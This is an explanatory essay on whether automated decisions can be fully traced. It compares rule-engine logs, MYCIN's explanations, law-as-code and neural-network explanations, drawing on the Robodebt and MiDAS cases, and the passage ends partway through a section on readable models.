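# Whether automated decisions can be fully traced, and how rule traces compare with explanations of neural networks

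## Decision records, explanations, and what completeness and faithfulness mean

An automated decision system takes facts about a case and returns an outcome, such as a loan granted or refused. People who are responsible for such decisions, or affected by them, often want to know what led to a particular outcome. Many people consider rule-based systems transparent, because someone can trace each outcome back to the rules behind it, and consider neural networks black boxes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of models that people can read directly, states the usual view of rule-based systems, that models made of "if-then" statements give human-understandable reasons for each prediction.

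Four kinds of system matter here. In a hand-written rule engine, people turn a policy, such as a lender's credit policy, into if-then statements, and a program checks each case against them. A constraint solver searches for an answer that meets a set of conditions, such as a hospital rota in which nobody works two nights running. The best-known type, the SAT solver, handles conditions on true-or-false variables. It either finds values that satisfy every condition or proves that none exist.

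Rule models learned from data look much like hand-written rules, but an algorithm derives them from past cases. In a decision tree, each case follows exactly one path of questions to an outcome. The rules in a decision set have no order, so two of them can apply to one case and disagree. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) point out in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that the model then needs a tie-break. A decision list puts its rules in order, and the first rule whose conditions hold "fires", meaning that it gives the outcome. Scoring systems are also readable. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes them as models in which each feature adds a few points and the total is compared with a threshold.

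A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by weighted connections. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The network learns the weights from data. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture.

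### A loan refusal and its log

Suppose a lender has two rules. Under Rule 1, it refuses the loan if the applicant's income is low (L) and the job is recent (J). Under Rule 2, it refuses the loan if the applicant's debt is high (D). Everyone else gets the loan. In logical notation, the lender refuses exactly when (L ∧ J) ∨ D is true, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

L, J and D are all true for one applicant. The engine checks the rules in order, finds that Rule 1 applies, refuses the loan and stops. Its log contains one line: "Rule 1 fired, loan refused."

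That line is accurate, since Rule 1 fired and produced the refusal. But if the applicant treats it as advice, gets a raise and applies again, Rule 1 no longer applies but Rule 2 does, and the lender refuses again. Paying off the debt alone also fails, because Rule 1 still applies. The applicant has to clear the debt and also fix either the income or the job, which nobody could learn from the log.

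### Traces and explanations

The log line is a fragment of an *execution trace*, the record of the steps a system ran to reach one decision. Any program on a deterministic computer can produce such a trace. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, describe the extreme case, in which a program can dump its whole memory at every instruction and a neural network can print all its weights and activations (the values its neurons pass on). They accept that these dumps reflect the real decision process, but judge them neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful except for the most trivial problems.

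An *explanation* answers a question about the decision. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define it as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. They add that it should let an observer judge how far a given input determined or influenced the output. In practice, people ask which factors mattered most, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases came out differently. For the refused applicant, the log partly answers the first question. It doesn't show whether changing a factor would have changed the outcome, and a reader could easily guess wrong from it.

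Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that answering these questions does not require following the "flow of bits" through the machine, just as questioning a person does not require following signals through their neurons. An investigator can change an input, run the system again and compare the results. This can explain a decision without a trace, whereas the loan log is a trace that does not explain the decision.

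Rerunning the system with changed facts can also mislead, as the loan case shows. Changing any one of the three facts about this applicant still results in a refusal, so a careless investigator who varied them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the same problem in credit denials where either of two factors triggers a penalty. Replacing one factor leaves the penalty in place, so measuring each factor's effect separately attributes the penalty to neither.

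Rerunning a decision two years later also requires the old inputs and the old version of the system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that automated systems do not store information about their decisions unless designers build them to. The word *traceability* often includes this record-keeping. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, with links back to design choices, data and responsible people. A lender could have a flawless trace of the refusal and still not know who set the threshold for "high debt", or why.

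### Three things "complete" can mean

When a vendor promises complete transparency, "complete" may describe the record, the reason or the list of influences.

A *complete record* contains everything a person needs to reproduce the decision exactly. The single log line is incomplete because it names Rule 1 without giving the rule's text as it stood that day. A record that also included the three facts about the applicant, both rules and their order would let anyone rerun the case. Neural networks can meet this standard too. Gilpin and colleagues note that revealing every mathematical operation and parameter always gives a "perfectly complete" explanation of a network. They worry that people cannot read such an explanation, and they expect more accurate explanations to be harder to read.

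A *sufficient reason* is a set of input facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if dropping any fact would break the guarantee. In the formal literature, a minimal sufficient reason is called an *abductive explanation*. The refused applicant has two minimal sufficient reasons: low income together with a recent job, and high debt alone.

In this case the conditions of the rule that fired form one of the two, but that is not always so. An applicant with none of the three problems gets the loan by default, and the log line (no rule fired, loan granted) contains no facts about the applicant, although two minimal sufficient reasons exist: acceptable debt with adequate income, and acceptable debt with an established job. Even when a rule does fire, its conditions may not guarantee the outcome. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023)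 gives a decision list where this happens because with other inputs an earlier rule could have fired first.

*Coverage* is the degree to which an explanation names everything that influenced the decision. Full coverage can be defined precisely for systems with true-or-false inputs. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines the "complete reason" for a decision as all its minimal sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the refused applicant, that is (L ∧ J) ∨ D. The paper allows a plain "because" only where a decision has a single minimal sufficient reason, so by its definition neither "because of your income and job" nor "because of your debt" is correct here. It does allow the statement that the refusal would stand *even if* the income were adequate, *because* the debt is high.

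Debt did not influence the run, because the engine stopped before it reached the debt rule. The applicant, however, is asking what the outcome depends on, and the run is a poor guide to that, because swapping the order of the two rules would change the log but not any decision. Marques-Silva counts a feature as relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason or, equivalently, to at least one *contrastive explanation*, a minimal set of input facts whose change can alter the decision. The refused applicant has two contrastive explanations, income with debt and job with debt, so every way of reversing the refusal involves changing debt, which the log leaves out.

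A system can supply any one of these without the other two. A memory dump may be a complete record, yet no reader can find a reason in it. "Your debt is high, and that is enough" gives a sufficient reason, but it omits income and job, and nobody can rerun the case from it without the rules. A letter that reads "we considered your income, employment and debt" has full coverage, but nobody can reproduce the decision from it, and it gives no reason that guarantees the outcome. Sheh and Monteath call this an attribute-identity explanation, which lists the inputs used but not how the system used them.

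All three can also hold for a decision based on a mistake. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), on auditing answers drawn from databases of linked facts, separately checks whether the recorded facts match the original documents, since a wrong number in the right format can pass every structural test. If a clerk added an extra zero to the applicant's debt, the record, the reason and the coverage could all be complete and the refusal would still be wrong.

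"Complete" also has narrower technical meanings. In work on input scores, it can mean that the scores add up to the quantity being divided among the inputs. In work on circuits, it can mean that the chosen part of a network contains everything involved in a behaviour.

### The same decisions from one neuron

These definitions do not depend on whether a system uses rules or neurons, and the loan policy shows why that distinction is a weak guide. An artificial neuron could take L, J and D as inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It could give income and job a weight of 1 each and debt a weight of 2, and refuse the loan when L + J + 2D is at least 2.

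| L | J | D | Two rules | L + J + 2D | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | grant | 0 | grant |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | grant | 1 | grant |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | grant | 1 | grant |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse | 2 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse | 3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse | 3 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | refuse | 4 | refuse |

The two systems agree on all eight possible applicants. Such a match doesn't depend on the choice of numbers, because any neuron with 0/1 inputs and a hard threshold computes some logical rule. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) starts from this fact and gives an example with less convenient weights, in which the neuron outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold, and if C is 1, both are needed.

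The loan neuron is also exactly the kind of scoring system that surveys list among the readable models, and its trace is better than the rule engine's. For the refused applicant, the neuron's record is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, against a threshold of 2. A reader can see that debt counted, and that removing the point for low income would leave 3, which is still a refusal.

A single neuron involves far fewer than ten billion operations. Shi and colleagues note that translating even one neuron into a convenient logical form is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as the number of inputs grows. Size and structure strongly affect whether a person can follow a decision, but they should be measured in each system, because a rule base can also be large and tangled.

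### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be readable, cover every input and still be false. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the system actually does. The standard statement comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who contrast it with *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. They describe a component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text for each of a model's decisions. The text will sound right, but it need not reflect how the model reached its output. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case because the judge will believe it.

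Jacovi and Goldberg reject both human approval and better results by users as tests of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

They are equally suspicious of models that people call inherently interpretable. That label has to be verified by the methods used for any other explanation, even when the model is a rule system. The loan log is faithful to the run, but it becomes unfaithful if a clerk presents it as an account of what kept the applicant from getting the loan.

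The definition leaves room for dispute about what an explanation should be faithful *to*. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. The rule engine and the neuron do not fit this assumption well. They make the same decision for every applicant, yet "Rule 1 fired" accurately describes how the engine reached its decision, and "the sum was 4" accurately describes how the neuron did. A test based on the assumption can therefore evaluate explanations of the decisions but not reports of the steps.

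Even when explanations are judged only against the system's decisions, different tests can give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues compare several tests, including one that keeps only the inputs named in an explanation and checks that the output stays the same, and another that removes those inputs and checks that the output changes. Suppose the explanation for the refused applicant is "high debt", and removing a fact means replacing it with its favourable value. The explanation passes the first test because the lender still refuses when only the debt is kept. It fails the second because the lender still refuses under Rule 1 when the debt is removed. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to explanations that don't specify what they claim. "High debt" could mean that the debt was enough for a refusal, which is true, or that the applicant would otherwise have had the loan,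 which is false.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations of learned models will probably never be found, because an explanation loses information by simplifying. They instead ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs. These seem the right questions to ask about a rule log as well.

How far a person can trace an automated decision to what produced it depends on the record or explanation the system offers: what it contains, what someone can prove from it, and which influences it omits. Whether systems built on rules or constraints allow more tracing than neural networks depends on the same things. Both answers also depend on whether a claim of complete transparency would pass the same tests if a neural network's maker had made it.

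## How a rule engine records a decision, and what the record leaves out

A rule engine stores its rules separately from the facts of the case. It compares the conditions of every rule with those facts, lists the rules whose conditions are all met, picks one and carries out its action. The action usually adds a new fact, such as "this applicant's income is low", which may meet the remaining conditions of another rule. The engine repeats this cycle until no rule is left to run or one of them closes the case. Programmers call this forward chaining because it runs from the facts towards a conclusion.

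The lender's engine needs intermediate rules of this sort because applicants report amounts, not labels. In this example, Rule A marks an income below 24,000 as low, Rule B marks a job held for less than a year as recent, and Rule C marks debt as high when it exceeds half the yearly income. Rules 1 and 2 refuse the loan as before. The lender has since added Rule 3, which grants the loan to anyone who has banked there for ten years, to keep loyal customers. The next applicant earns 21,000 a year, started work five months ago, owes 14,000 and has been a customer for twelve years.

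When these facts enter, Rules A, B, C and 3 all match. Rules 1 and 2 don't match yet, because the engine has not stored "low income", "recent job" or "high debt". It has to choose among the four that do, and programmers call the method of choosing *conflict resolution*. The simplest method takes the rules in the order in which someone listed them. OPS5, an influential rule language of around 1980, preferred the rule that matched the newest facts and, after that, the rule with more conditions. Many current engines let the author give each rule a numerical priority. The method can decide the case:

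| How the engine chooses | Rules that fire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Listed order (A, B, C, 1, 2, 3) | A, B, C, 1 | refuse |
| Newest fact first; the clerk typed in the years as a customer last | 3 | grant |
| Newest fact first; the clerk typed in the debt last | C, 2 | refuse |

Rule 3 has a *negative overlap* with both Rule 1 and Rule 2, meaning that it can apply to the same case as either of them but give a different outcome. Under the newest-fact method, the outcome then depends on the order in which a clerk fills in the form, which the lender probably didn't intend. The log entry "Rule 3 fired, loan granted" would still be accurate, but a reader could discover the problem from the log only if it also recorded the facts in order of entry, every rule that matched at each turn, and the method of choosing among them.

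An engine can easily store all of that along with the rules, and the complete record would still be short, but many logs hold less. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. The format closest to what he was looking for came from Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against written policies. Its log keeps the input, the result and the policy version, but not where the input came from or whether a person overrode the result.

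### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, worked in the opposite direction, called backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism, and looked up the rules that could determine it. Each condition in those rules became a new goal, with rules of its own. If MYCIN had no rule for a goal, it asked the doctor. It also had less need to choose among competing rules, because it tried every rule relevant to a goal and combined their results, each weighted by a "certainty factor".

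As MYCIN ran, it built a record that Scott, Clancey and colleagues call a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal and how MYCIN had pursued it, including any rules that failed and the condition each failed on. The loan log has no such record. A doctor could move around the tree with two commands. WHY went up from a question to the rule that needed the answer and the goal that rule served, and HOW went down from a conclusion to whatever had established it.

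In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints Rule 037, which it is using to determine the organism's category. It has already established three of the rule's conditions: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, one level higher, which uses the category to identify the organism.

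The doctor then moves down the chain of reasoning and asks how MYCIN determined the organism's relation to oxygen. MYCIN displays Rule 027 and the certainties it produced, 0.8 for an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that avoids it. When the doctor asks how MYCIN determined that the organism is gram-negative, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

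MYCIN could also explain some omissions. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* shows a doctor asking whether the program had considered steroids. It replies that Rule 543 could have used this information, but that it had already established that the patient was not receiving steroids. It had inferred this with Rule 395 from an earlier answer about the patient's resistance to infection.

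These explanations were probably faithful, because MYCIN assembled the English text of each rule from the rule itself, using templates for about 60 building blocks. The doctor therefore read a translation of what the engine had run. Scott and colleagues describe one weakness, in how the system explained its interpreter, the part of the program that decides when to try which rule. The explanation routines couldn't read the interpreter's code, so programmers had written their own understanding of it into those routines. A later change to the interpreter could have made the explanations wrong without anyone noticing.

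### What Clancey could not find in the rules

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He expected the explanation facility to do most of the teaching, but found that it helped students surprisingly little. One of his examples is a rule for prescribing antibiotics: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

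Tetracycline binds to growing bone and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. People don't want black teeth, so doctors avoid giving children the drug. MYCIN's rule contains none of this reasoning. The program could report that the patient was six and that the rule had fired, but it couldn't explain to a student why age mattered. If a child were dying and no other drug would work, a doctor might accept stained teeth, but someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would endanger the child's life or only affect the child's appearance.

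Adding the reason for a rule is hard. Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a reason only slowly and tentatively. An explanation also has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the chemistry of how the drug binds, though Clancey thought most people would be content to know that it discolors children's teeth. A plausible but false reason can still help people remember a sound rule. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose, and they kept using the idea as a memory aid after researchers had discredited it.

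The trace also left out MYCIN's strategy. An experienced doctor diagnosing meningitis has a plan for which possibilities to consider first. MYCIN established that the infection was meningitis before it asked whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had written the conditions in that order, but the program could not give the author's reason. Other sequences had no reason behind them. MYCIN tried rules that served the same goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had entered the rules. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was Rule 535 and the steroids rule was Rule 543. The trace looked equally orderly in both cases, so a student could mistake the numerical order for medical judgement.

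Even within a rule, the order of the conditions could carry meaning. One MYCIN rule begins with the conditions that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. Their order makes no difference in logic, but the age condition had to come first to stop the program from asking whether a small child drank. Clancey calls the age condition a screening clause. It records the social assumption that children are not alcoholics, but in the rule it looks just like medical evidence.

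He makes a similar point about the certainty factors. In rules about causes, the number generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment, so a doctor who reads "0.8" in the trace can't tell how much reflects likelihood and how much reflects importance.

Clancey's remedy was to store more kinds of knowledge beside the rules: the strategy for using them, the categories that organise them, and the support, or causal argument, behind each one. He describes a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis was that an alcoholic may breathe in organisms from the mouth and throat and has weaker defences against them.

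Ten years after the original article, Clancey was less sure what a justification for a rule would be. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) writes that the MYCIN team had thought of it as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now preferred the term *design rationale*. People can rationalise a rule in many ways, for or against, as circumstances change, and a useful rationale records what was wrong with the previous version when people used it. He also came to think that whether a system is a "glass box" that people can see into depends on how its design fits the practices of those who use it. If he could start again, he would give medical students the program and challenge them to find cases that defeated it.

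This revision seems right for both medical and lending rules, and it makes it less likely that an engineer could complete the trace by attaching one true reason to each rule. A more modest record, which an organisation can keep, is a dated note of who chose a rule, which alternative they rejected and what failure came before the choice.

### Outward from the rule

Clancey's two accounts of the tetracycline rule give different age cut-offs, 8 years in the earlier one and 7 in the later. Either version would run, and their traces would differ only in that number. Similarly, the lender's trace shows the figure of 24,000 but not who chose it.

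Applying a vague term involves a similar hidden choice. Rule B uses the date the applicant's job began. If she moved from one branch of a company to another five months ago, a clerk has to decide whether that was a new job. Once the clerk enters "5 months", the engine treats it as a plain number, and even a careful log won't show that it depended on the clerk's judgment.

A chain of rules can accurately end with "You said so," but the program has no information about what lies behind that input. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, observes that a trace faithfully reflects the data the system received, which may differ from the data it should have received. A complete record is enough to replay a decision, but he adds that an investigator judging one also needs to know whether the right data was available and whether the system suited the purpose.

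Public agencies also have to turn statutes into rules. Two large failures show what a trace can and can't reveal about these earlier choices.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known publicly as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid social security. It was about as simple as such systems get. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the royal commission into Robodebt described it as "a system of business rules" that could not go beyond the actions those rules defined.

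The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records and divided it evenly among the year's fortnights. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the system invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. Those who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

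A casual worker might earn $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights and then have no work for the other sixteen. She claims benefits during those sixteen and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows $13,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26 to get $500. It infers that she hid $500 in every fortnight she was out of work. A perfect trace would contain no arithmetic errors and would list the annual figure, the division, the $500, the reported zero, the difference, the lack of a reply and the debt.

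According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people in this way, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money and pay a further A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved another settlement in June 2026, with A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants.

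The trace would have exposed the bad inference to anyone who read it and knew that casual work is irregular. It includes the division by 26 next to a reported income that contradicts the result. In a test case in 2019, another judge found that the decision-maker had no probative material to support the assumption of equal earnings. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* adds that the government held evidence against that assumption in the income the person had already reported. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that, with an algorithm this simple, the harms were entirely predictable from the outset.

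By the end of 2016 critics were publicly attacking the averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful, but the scheme went on for almost three more years. The trace could not show whether averaging was legal, because that depended on how the Social Security Act required officials to calculate income. A log of rule firings also leaves out the advice officials received and what they told others. The department responsible for the policy had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating in line with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet.

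A good trace would have helped to identify which debts the court's declarations covered, because that depended on where each income figure came from. The declarations covered debts for which the government had relied solely on averaging, but not debts that officials had worked out from payslips or bank statements. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action received no money for this reason.

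The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. It also addressed two things the rules left out, recommending that every new policy proposal state whether it needed a change in the law and that agencies document the basis for their assumptions.

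### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. For almost two years, the system decided many fraud cases without active human oversight. When the first official figures came out, state reviewers had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, and the Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate in those the computer had decided.

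The agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a penalty and the person had not appealed. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the breakdown. MiDAS alone had resolved 40,195 of the cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and an investigator had then looked at them. The agency reversed 44% of these, so human review helped considerably but still left a very high error rate. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

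The cause is less clear here than in Robodebt, so it is harder to say what a trace would have revealed. Gongwer, a news service that covers Michigan politics, noted that the state had never really said whether the system had malfunctioned or had worked as designed with the wrong settings. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

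If the settings were wrong, a full trace would have included them, and a reviewer who read a few dozen cases might have noticed that ordinary claims were triggering accusations. According to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), one reason the agency reversed cases was that a fraud finding can't stand without an overpayment. A trace showing a fraud finding and an overpayment of zero would have made that error obvious.

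Now suppose the import failed to copy a claimant's letter of explanation from the old system. Many rule programs treat a fact as false if they have no record of it, so such a program would carry on as though the claimant had never written. The trace would accurately record that the program found no letter, but it would record the same thing for a claimant who really had not written. Only a comparison with the old system could distinguish the two cases.

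The archive alone would not have shown that anything was wrong, either. Solozobov points out that a wrongly accused person who never appeals leaves the same records as a rightly accused one. Nobody had contested any of the 62,784 cases in Michigan's review, and they looked settled until the state reopened them.

### Law written as code

Some of these omissions are avoidable, and people have been working on the gap between statute and program for forty years. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of an actual statute into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical rules. The 1981 Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. The corresponding rule has almost the same shape:

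*x* is a citizen under section 1(1) **if** *x* was born in the United Kingdom on date *d*, **and** *d* is after the Act came into force, **and** *y* is a parent of *x*, **and** *y* was a citizen or settled in the United Kingdom on *d*.

Prolog works backwards from the goal, as MYCIN did, and can show its chain of rules in the same way. Here the chain leads to numbered sections of an Act of Parliament, whereas the justification for MYCIN's tetracycline rule was somewhere in the medical literature. Because a rule of nationality law has Parliament's authority, the section number provides much of the justification a citizen could ask for. It doesn't explain why Parliament wanted the rule, but an official who applies the law rarely has to know that.

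The Act also contains terms like "good character" that none of its rules define, so the program had to leave these to its user's judgement. Missing facts were another difficulty, because Prolog treats any statement it cannot prove as false, a convention known as negation as failure. This suits the Act's provision for abandoned babies, who count as having been born in the country to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Elsewhere it is dangerous, because the program could conclude that a person who has lost their birth certificate was born abroad.

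*Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a language for writing tax and benefit law as code. Programmers paste the statute into the source file and write the code for each article directly beneath it, so that a lawyer can sit with them and check the code against the text. When an article changes, the programmers can see which lines to revise.

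Catala also handles conflicts differently from the loan engine. Statutes tend to state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in several others, and Catala keeps this structure by building each definition from a base case and a set of exceptions. The program uses the base case unless an exception overrides it. If two exceptions apply and nobody has stated which has priority, the program stops with an error. The lender's rules 1 and 3 would have produced that error the first time a low-paid newcomer to a job was also a long-standing customer. Someone at the lender would then have had to decide which rule took priority, a choice that OPS5's newest-fact method makes silently.

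Merigoux and colleagues proved that the central steps in translating Catala into ordinary program code preserve its meaning. They then coded the rules for French family benefits in Catala and, in doing so, found a bug in the government's official implementation. This is fairly strong evidence for the method, because people depended on the official system and the researchers were not looking for that bug specifically.

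LegalRuleML, a format for legal rules that became an international standard in 2021, lets each rule carry a pointer to the provision it came from, the dates on which it was in force and the identity of whoever interpreted it. It can also hold two competing interpretations of one provision. *Rules, Computation and Politics* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2023) examines what still goes unrecorded, namely the choices that programmers made, largely unnoticed, when they turned the law on French housing benefits into code.

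If Australian officials had been required to write Robodebt this way, someone would have had to put a provision of the Social Security Act above the line of code that divides by 26. The royal commission concluded that averaging departed from the method the Act required, so an honest programmer would have found no provision to put there. This requirement is a better safeguard than a trace because it can expose the error before the first letter goes out. But it still relies on someone to compare the code with the law and object, and the Robodebt officials already had the legal advice and went ahead anyway. It also wouldn't have prevented Michigan's import fault, since a faithful translation of the law would have received the same incomplete files.

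### How fully different systems can fill in a record

Solozobov's *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, published in April 2026, compares rule engines with other types of system by how well each can fill a six-part record. It rates the contents "full" if the system produces them by default and "partial" if it needs extra tools or logging. When a system can't supply the contents, the paper distinguishes those that don't exist in any recoverable form from those that exist inside the system but that nobody can extract ("hidden").

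| Part of the record | Rule engine | Learned model plus rules | Learned model with human review | Group of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and context | full | partial | partial | partial |
| Decision logic | full | full | full | hidden |
| Thresholds and boundaries | full | full | partial | unrecoverable |
| Signs of decision quality | full | partial | partial | hidden |
| Overrides and escalation | full | full | partial | unrecoverable |
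| Time and order | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Share rated "full" | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The agents in the last column are language models that split a task among themselves, use outside tools and combine the results. The paper leaves out simpler agents with fixed tools.

These numbers come from an analytical assessment, not an experiment. One author rated 24 combinations by argument, using a record format he designed, and did not inspect any working systems. He gives his reasons for each rating and checks that the ranking holds under some changes. With half credit for "partial", the scores become 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. The order stays the same, but the learned model is much closer to the rule engine, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the scoring.

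The learned model in the second row gets full marks for its decision logic because an engineer can store the weights and reproduce the output exactly. Solozobov's paper on the record format gives a less favourable description, in which the format captures the authorisation around a purely learned model's output but not the model's internal reasoning. Both descriptions are fair, since a complete record need not contain a reason that anyone can read. The learned model loses marks on matters such as where its inputs came from and what criteria the human reviewers applied, and an organisation could improve many of these with better record-keeping.

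The first row scores rule engines too high. They receive full marks for inputs and context because their rules define which facts they need. Robodebt's rules did this too, and a system of its type would score 0.83 under this scheme. Solozobov warns that the score describes the evidence a design naturally produces, not whether anyone is governing the system properly.

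## From the rule that fired to a reason that suffices

Rule engines do well in comparisons like Solozobov's partly because people can read the rules they run. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that learned models should be just as readable whenever the stakes are high, as in bail, medicine and credit. Engineers can restrict a model's form, for example to a handful of rules or a short table of points, so that the model itself serves as the explanation.

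The usual alternative is to train a black box and then a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation has to be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is false and nobody knows which. An imitation can also match the outcomes for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with. An imitation could match its predictions by using race. Its explanation would then be that a defendant is high-risk because he is black, although the original model never used race.

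People often defend black boxes as more accurate. Rudin thinks this is mostly untrue for data arranged in meaningful columns, like a credit file. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about a person. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of this learned list, which predicts arrest within two years:

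1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake, whereas the list needs only three facts. Rudin also expects such lists to exist, because she suspects that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and when they do, at least one of them is probably simple. Readable models can even end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but reading the results helped her team correct the data, which improved performance significantly.

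This is a convincing case against buying an unreadable model for tabular data before trying a readable one. It leaves open how much someone can learn about a single decision by reading the model.

### Why a readable model may still need explaining

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) propose testing whether a person who inspects a model by hand can find a set of facts about the case that guarantees the outcome and contains nothing unnecessary. They argue that even decision trees and decision lists generally fail this test.

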